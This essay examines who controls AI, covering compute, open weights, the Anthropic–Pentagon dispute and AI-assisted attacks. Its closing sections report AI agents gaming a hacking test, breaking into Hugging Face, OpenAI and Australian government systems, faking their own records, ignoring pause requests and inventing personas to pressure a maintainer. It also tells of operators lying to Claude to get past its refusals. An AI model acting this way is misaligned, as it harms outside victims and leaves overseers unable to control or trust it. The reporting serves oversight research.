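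Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the number of operations had typically been too high.

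This is a problem for any government that uses training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the most capable models may fall below that threshold.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Someone who obtains a trained model's weights doesn't need to train it. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest models from American companies. Developers of open-weight models cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Export controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of a new capability, but once an open-weight model has it, the controls mostly limit how many copies people can run.

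Running a single copy of a model takes little hardware. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model, and 16 would leave some memory for the computation. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary AI servers, and the world stock of AI chips is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, so no plausible licensing system would detect so few.

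Huang testified in defense of open models, arguing that researchers can examine them and improve their safety. This is a good argument, since outside researchers can do far more with a model's weights than with a company's website. But a developer that publishes the weights can no longer correct or withdraw the model if the research reveals a serious danger.

Companies can also lose control of their model weights. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a public forum. A one-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under 15 minutes. Laboratories can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves their networks and how many employees can access the weights. Those precautions don't stop a competitor from querying a model many thousands of times and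 training its own model on the answers, which can reproduce some of the original's abilities without access to its weights.

The spread of open-weight models takes control from governments and large firms and gives it to a great many individuals, which makes misuse harder to prevent. This undermines the claim that states and firms control deployment. AI can still be described as a tool, however, because people, not the AI systems themselves, download the weights and choose what to do with them.

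### Why large data centres still matter

The largest companies still spend heavily on data centres even though the price of a given capability falls quickly, partly because efficiency also helps whoever has the most compute. A laboratory that learns to train last year's model for a sixth of the price will usually spend the savings on a better one. It also needs compute for the many experiments required to discover new methods. Kaplan stressed how much algorithms matter but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

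Deployment also needs a great deal of hardware, and the amount grows with the number of users. Two servers can run a model for a small group, but not for hundreds of millions of customers or for a company that wants 100,000 agents working at once. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute still goes to users other than the leading laboratories, and that the laboratories could use a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast factories can make chips.

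Control of compute, then, mainly determines who reaches a capability first and how widely anyone can use it. This substantially supports the state-centric view, because a small criminal group with one stolen model can do much less than a government or company running a million copies, and the owners of large data centres are easy to identify. But controlling compute gives no lasting protection against a capability that is dangerous even at small scale, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software.

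### Are states and firms a single controller?

Events in 2026 suggest that a government cannot simply tell a company what its AI should do, although the state-centric view tends to group states and firms together as if governments had that power.

In April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and restricted access to it, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June the company released a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A private company thus decided who could have a powerful means of attack, a decision that would traditionally belong to a defence ministry. Others were likely to build similar models before long, so the restriction was useful mainly because it gave defenders a head start.

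California sued OpenAI in November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which agents running on the company's own machines had carried out. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case supports the state-centric view because there is an identifiable firm that a court can hold responsible and punish. But the state sued four months after the attack, and its central complaint is that OpenAI failed to control its agents. Liability may well make companies more careful, but it cannot stop an attack that is already under way.

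The clearest test is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The relationship broke down in early 2026, when Anthropic declined to remove two restrictions on the model's use. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, these concerned lethal autonomous warfare and the surveillance of American citizens. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

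The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that President Trump and Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The department could have let its contract with Anthropic end without taking these steps, and the court called the record offered to justify them "slim".

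Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had used two different legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In August a California judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

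On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

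The government and Anthropic each kept a different kind of control. The government could shut Anthropic out of a valuable market, which would frighten many companies into agreeing, but it did not get Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the chance to apply them in work for the Pentagon, which can look for other suppliers that accept its terms.

The appeals court's majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design so that it did not perform national security work. On that reasoning, even the strongest military in the world could not be sure of controlling an AI system it had paid for, because someone else had trained it. The fear was of the company rather than the machine, so it fits a theory about human actors, but it fits poorly with the idea that states and firms are one controller.

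### The power of firms over states

Hammond-Errey (2026) argues in *Architectures of AI* that technology companies have become national security actors in their own right. They hold much of the data, connectivity, computing capacity and skilled labour that governments need to fight or to decide whether to fight. The article cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the global cloud infrastructure market. A company in this position could coerce a smaller state by withdrawing a service during a conflict, influence it through the information its officials and voters see, or offer it incentives to make a particular decision.

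Much of the article concerns what companies could do, and potential power is easy to exaggerate, but some companies have used theirs. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, following reports that the unit had used the company's cloud in the mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many governments would find it far harder to replace a supplier than Israel would, because Israel is rich and has a strong technology industry.

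Even the United States has trouble controlling the firms it relies on. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, attribute this to a dilemma. A government wants contractors who know more than it does, but the more they know, the harder they are to supervise, and strict supervision hinders the work that made them useful. Johansen and Kruck trace the resulting shifts in US policy on autonomous weapons. Officials first developed technology jointly with companies, then regulated them lightly, then tried to build up the government's own expertise, and later turned to strict rules.

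This theory fits the Anthropic dispute fairly well. Rivalry with China makes the government want more control, while rapid technical progress makes it more dependent on private experts. When the Pentagon insisted on control, it gave up the use of some of the most capable models available.

The opposing view is that firms are gradually becoming part of the state. Davutoğlu points out in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that the US government has not nationalised the leading AI companies, yet it controls where advanced chips can go, seeks early access to new models and tests them for defence work. A firm that plans its growth around export controls is already working within a government's limits. Recent political events support this view. House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report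 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of the incoming Democratic majorities have promised further oversight of Nvidia and AI companies.

Both arguments are right, but about different states. The United States can discipline an American AI company, though doing so causes the country some harm. A smaller country usually cannot, and it may depend on the company for the service and on the US government for permission to import the chips. Most of the world's governments therefore do not control AI, although some other states do.

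### Owning a system and directing it

Ownership is only one of several links between people and what an AI system does. When an insurer uses an agent to process claims, for example, a cloud company might own the chips, an AI laboratory might have trained the model, and a software firm might have built the agent and set its permissions, while the insurer gives it instructions. This arrangement is ordinary, since the large cloud companies all host other developers' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, along with open-weight ones, as Epoch AI notes.

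Any of the four companies could stop the agent. The cloud company could suspend the account, for example, and the software firm could revoke the permissions. But each company might see only part of what the agent does. Cloud companies generally avoid inspecting their customers' work, for good privacy reasons, so an agent that rented compute for itself might look much like any other customer as long as someone paid the bill.

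Outsiders know even less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, for training and for running finished models. These estimates are more informative than a list of owners, but they still measure how much work the chips do and not what the work is for.

When one firm fills every role, responsibility is no longer divided, but the firm still has to know what its agents are doing. In July, OpenAI had built the model and set up the evaluation, and it was running the agents, but the agents still broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI could have shut them down at any point, but to direct them it would also have needed to see where they were heading before they got there.

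## How much harm has come from misuse and from competition between states?

People have deliberately caused a great deal of harm with AI, and this supports the state-centric view fairly well. The evidence about competition between states is weaker. Rivalry has changed budgets, trade rules and safety policies, but the outcome strategists fear most, a war or crisis caused by an AI race, has not happened.

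### Cyberattacks that people direct

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets, and a program built around Claude Code then divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude.

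Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. The operators stepped in at a few decision points, such as before Claude moved from scouting to attacking and before it extracted data. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The operators kept control of the campaign throughout, although Claude was an imperfect tool. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators had to lie to it, claiming that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude also overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything, which made the campaign less efficient.

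That group was well resourced, but by the following summer anyone could download similar software for free. ARTEX, released in July 2026, is an open-source tool for testing an organisation's defences by attacking them. The operator sets a goal, and the program plans and carries out the steps. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of an FBI alert from November, reports that criminals were using ARTEX by August. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

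The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, with little effect. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal, though some belong to legitimate researchers.

On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The targets since at least October include government and law enforcement. The FBI gave no number of victims, identified no culprits and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US cybersecurity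 agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

Companies have published more precise figures. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike counted more than 200 targets in another campaign by a group based in China, which planted malware at nine of them. The Hacker News reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in the campaigns documented so far. It is reasonable to assume that people set the goals in the unnamed incidents behind the FBI's warning, but the public evidence does not establish this.

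The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes the attacks to human "threat actors" and says the AI agents search exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run. It does not estimate what share of the work the agents did alone. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

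That does not hold for every attacker. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic caught using swarms of agents against about 50 organisations. In a month, the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment.

### What Japan's figures do and don't show

Japan has published the most striking numbers, because its businesses must report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. The daily average was about 10 in September, which had 303 reports in total, and between three and four in the previous fiscal year.

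The regulator's figures do not show who set the goals of these attacks or how much of each attack AI carried out. Many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, and the timing fits the spread of ARTEX, but this evidence does not show how many would have happened without AI.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. On 13 November, an attack on one Japanese service provider, Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received between April and mid-October. A private survey described in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) found only 237 breach cases in November, so it cannot have counted each affected company separately.

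The number of victims is similarly unclear. Leaks in Japan since April have exposed about 260 million personal records, roughly twice the country's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that this total counts many people more than once. The total also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of leaked records could be higher.

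### Fraud, sexual abuse and biology

Security agencies focus most on hacking, but it may not be the most common misuse of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. It also documents scammers using cloned voices to get money, including cases in which company executives authorised transfers of millions. People set the goal in these cases, and the AI usually produces only the image or the voice.

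AI plays a larger role in some frauds. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not make.

The evidence on biological weapons is mostly about what could happen. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The International AI Safety Report found that AI can supply laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments. The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the report also found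 substantial uncertainty about how much this adds to real-world risk, because making a biological weapon involves practical obstacles that advice alone does not remove.

Anthropic has since published five cases of worrying biological research. In one, a researcher used Claude while planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards restricted the researcher to its weaker models, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic does not consider the five cases evidence of an imminent attack. The research could also have medical uses, so even the intent is uncertain. Biological misuse is therefore a projected harm, like the worst forms of loss of control, although people often list it beside cybercrime as if the evidence for both were similar.

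### How states have used AI

Governments use AI to spy on other countries and on their own citizens. One group in Anthropic's report matches Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. If a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents kept rewriting it until the product no longer detected it.

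The fair measure of AI's contribution to this harm is the difference between what the group did and what it would have done without AI. Midnight Blizzard was breaking into government networks years before language models could write malware, so many of these victims would probably have faced an attack anyway. Anthropic calls this difference "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The automatic rewriting is a clear example, since responding to a new detection used to take an attacker considerable time and money.

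British officials draw the same distinction. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That figure is not limited to incidents involving AI, so it is evidence that states are dangerous, but not that AI has made them more dangerous.

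AI may have helped domestic surveillance more, because that used to need so much labour. In Mali, a person who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that compiles a file on any phone number. The service could perhaps have bought a similar system or hired a team of programmers, but AI let one person do most of the work. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped development but left the finished system running on local models.

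In Iran, units linked to the security services used Claude to build tools for identifying and profiling citizens. One organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Operators in China used Claude to prepare official briefings on dissidents and ethnic minorities. The harm to these people depends on what the police do next, which is hard to observe from outside.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia had both deployed drones that use computer vision to lock onto a target. Human pilots would have flown drones at many of the same targets, so the harm done through AI is the extra hits, mostly when jamming cuts the radio link and an ordinary drone would miss. Neither army has much reason to publish a count of those hits. Anthropic also found Russian developers working on a drone swarm, and a group in Yemen that had used Claude to develop software for a guided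 rocket and had tested the rocket in the field. Neither case included a known attack.

These examples come disproportionately from America's adversaries, partly because of how Anthropic finds them. Anthropic does not offer its services in China, Russia or Iran, so any government user there is already breaking its rules. An American agency with a contract is a customer, as the Pentagon was before its dispute with Anthropic, and a list of policy violations would not show whom the agency's use of Claude harmed.

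### What competition has changed so far

State espionage is both misuse and interstate competition, so adding the harm from each counts some of it twice. Apart from espionage, the observed effects of competition are mostly changes in what governments and companies do.

The most visible effect of competition between states is spending. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, and said that it would secure American leadership in AI. But the companies also expected to make money, and would presumably have built many data centres without a Chinese rival. Government spending is better evidence of rivalry. In 2024 China set up a 344-billion-yuan fund (about $47.5 billion) for its chip industry, while American export controls were cutting off its supply. The controls are another observed effect of the rivalry,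 and have been costly for companies on both sides.

Governments and companies have also relaxed safety commitments. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order that followed made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. Two weeks later, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Its executives cited a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

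Other companies have cited commercial rivals rather than rival states. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause development unilaterally, arguing that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers to set the pace. This commercial rivalry would exist even if every AI company were in the same country, so it is weak evidence for a theory about states. A company also has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

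These changes probably increase risk, but it is hard to trace any particular injury to them. Someone would have to show that, without the rivalry, a company would have kept a safeguard that would have prevented the injury.

Competition between states could do much more harm than it has so far. One government might attack another to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI, or a crisis might escalate because both sides had rushed unreliable systems into service. Neither has happened. Armies have used AI in Ukraine, but Russia did not invade because of an AI race. The state-centric view's most serious claim about competition is therefore a projection, as are warnings about a catastrophic loss of control.

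A defender of the state-centric view can reply that wars and arms races have happened many times, whereas no AI system has ever taken power from people. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. This history gives the projection about war a firmer basis, but it doesn't show whether AI makes rival states more likely to fight. An AI war hasn't happened yet either, so anyone who takes that risk seriously cannot dismiss loss of control merely because its worst case hasn't occurred.

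### What incident counts can and cannot show

The public record contains far more cases of misuse than of loss of control. This record shows that misuse is common and growing, but it is much weaker evidence of how the two dangers compare.

First, people report incidents selectively. Victims of fraud may keep quiet from embarrassment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most evidence on harmful fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement. AI companies see only how their own products are used. Anthropic can study an attacker who uses Claude, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a private server leaves no record with any AI company. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report are the most notable, not typical. If only the company running an AI agent knows that it took an unauthorised action, the public may never find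 out, because the company has little incentive to publicise it.

Most counts also lack a denominator. The nine successful intrusions out of 200 targets give a success rate, but the FBI's warning and CISA's "numerous" incidents do not. Comparing misuse with loss of control would require knowing how many people try to misuse AI and how many agents run unsupervised with enough access to do serious damage. If 1,000 people tried to misuse AI for every such agent, misuse would cause ten times as many serious incidents even if each agent were 100 times as likely as each person to cause one.

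The third difficulty is how each record classifies cause and intent. The International AI Safety Report relies on two databases for its data on fake content. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and some of its entries also carry codes from a scheme developed at MIT. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Anthropic has built a third kind of record from 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

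| Record | What gets in | How it treats cause | How it treats intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Names the alleged developer, deployer and victim | Only in added codes |
| MIT codes in that database | Incidents already in the database | Human, AI or other | Intentional if the outcome was expected in pursuit of a goal |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards found in news reports | Development, use or malfunction of an AI system | Not part of the definition of an incident |
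| Anthropic's dataset | Accounts banned for cyber violations | The account's user | Implied by the violation |

Anthropic's dataset and threat reports can only attribute harm to people, because every account has a user. The AI Incident Database is more open, but its basic entry still names a developer and a deployer for the system, so a company whose agent disobeyed it is listed in the same role as a company that did the damage deliberately. The OECD's categories have a similar problem, since "use" covers both crimes and honest mistakes.

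The MIT codes come closest to what is needed, because they can list an AI system as the cause and they record intent separately. But they do not specify whose goal counts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, one careful coder could call the outcome unintentional because OpenAI did not want it, while another could call it intentional because the agents broke in while pursuing a goal. Choosing between these answers requires a record of what the agents did and why, which usually only the company that ran them has.

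## What happened when AI agents acted without permission in 2026?

Outsiders have read much of that record for the break-in at Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three researchers work in its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. They had the agents' messages to one another and their chains of thought, the running notes a model writes as it works. When they discuss an agent's motives, they mean what it wrote there.

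### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI cleared its experiments to restart on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

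Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of tasks the flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking other agents for ideas. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but within a few hours more than 50 were using the same improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

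Most of the discussion was about cheating. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not included. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that none of this improved their scores.

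The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the rest useful information. One volunteer wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agents also got in each other's way, raised false alarms and ignored requests to pause.

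The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs, which might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it got access to files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and about 700 took part in all. Of 533 agents already established on the message board and still active, more than 90% joined. By early on 12 July the agents had reached private databases and code.

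The investigators had AI software label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but they did not have time to check the labels carefully. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 hoped to find a solution to their task, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its notes, then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

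As far as anyone knows, the attack lost most of its force by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but do not know which. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the break-in on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents, a week before their owner realised that the agents were responsible.

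During that week, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a cluster of linked computers that supported OpenAI's research virtual machines. According to OpenAI, they also reached passwords and keys that programs use to log in to cloud services. A security alert that day prompted OpenAI to start shutting down the test runs. On 20 July its staff connected the activity with the attack, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

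OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent this. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since 12 May, and one internal team saw some of the messages later that month. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic crashed the service that carried the messages. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know what the internal team had seen. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed within days.

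### How far the evidence can be trusted

The investigators had unusually good access. They read about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, which they estimate cover just over 90% of what agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Those dates exclude the later compromise of OpenAI's own computers, and the public depends on OpenAI's account of that event.

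Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a problem because other agents running the same model had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the software often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. They also could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. These problems make the findings about motives less certain, but they cast much less doubt on the break-in itself, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a timeline of it.

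The agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' notes suggest that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and in a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring, but a record altered to fool a machine can also mislead a person, and skilful falsification would be harder to find.

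### Britain and Australia

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government agency that tests advanced models, had a similar incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

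Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it admits that several cases came close to causing it.

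AISI accepts part of the blame because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters and never specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not finish the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI does not know when, or to what extent, the agents treated their targets as real rather than as part of the test.

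The Australian breaches were the earliest of these incidents but the last to become public. On 18 June, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, and Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) notes that it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI confirmed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government sites without authorisation during training and evaluation while looking for answers to their tasks.

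The known harm was small. The agents obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached patient records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI judged that activity on a fourth site was consistent with ordinary public access.

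The delay in discovering and reporting the breach is more worrying. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. That was 84 days after the breach. The government's own systems had not detected it either, so for about two months neither the company running the agents nor the state whose website they had entered knew about it.

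OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records, and it is now reviewing tests going back to November 2025. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how hard companies look, and some of any increase over the next year may come from better searching.

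### Whose purposes did the agents serve?

A fair test of the view that AI is a tool is to ask who set the goal, who chose the target, who benefited and who could stop the system. The espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025 is a useful comparison because people directed it throughout.

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the target? | Who benefited? | Who could stop it? |
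|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The operators | The operators | The operators | The operators, at each approval point |
| Australian websites, June 2026 | OpenAI set the tasks | The agents | Nobody | OpenAI, which found out in August |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI set the tasks, but the agents pursued a passing score | The agents | Nobody | OpenAI and Hugging Face, once they noticed |
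| AISI's test, July 2026 | AISI set the task | The agents | Nobody | AISI, within an hour of the alert |

The tool framing is partly right about the agents' goals. In every case, people set the original task, and the agents' projects grew out of it. But when OpenAI asked its agents to break into a program through a particular flaw, the agents tried to get a passing score by other means, which developers call reward hacking. As the days went by, many of the agents also took on assignments from other agents that had little to do with their own tasks.

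The tool framing is weakest at explaining what the agents targeted. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, and nobody at AISI chose the open-source project. Someone defending the framing could reply that a missile with a faulty guidance system may destroy a house that nobody aimed at, and it is still a weapon. Unlike a missile, though, the agents repeatedly looked for another way in when they were blocked. People who want to predict what such a system will hit next therefore have to consider what it is trying to achieve.

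Asking who benefited normally helps investigators find a culprit, but it doesn't help here. OpenAI got unreliable test results, a costly investigation and a lawsuit, and the agents got no higher score. An intelligence agency that asked who stood to gain from an attack on Hugging Face might have wrongly suspected a rival company or a foreign government. Such a mistake could lead a government to punish the wrong party.

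The best evidence for the tool framing is that the owners could switch the agents off. AISI's staff ended the incident there by stopping the agents' runs. OpenAI could also have stopped its agents at any time, but the alert that led it to act came 11 days after the first message on the rebuilt message board. These cases clearly meet one condition for loss of control, since nobody was effectively directing the agents. The other condition is that people could not readily stop them. That would be hard to show, because the main obstacle was that people did not know what the agents were doing, rather than that the agents resisted. OpenAI's case came closest, since agents with administrator access to the computers that support a test might be able to interfere with attempts to end it.

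### Bad tests or an early loss of control?

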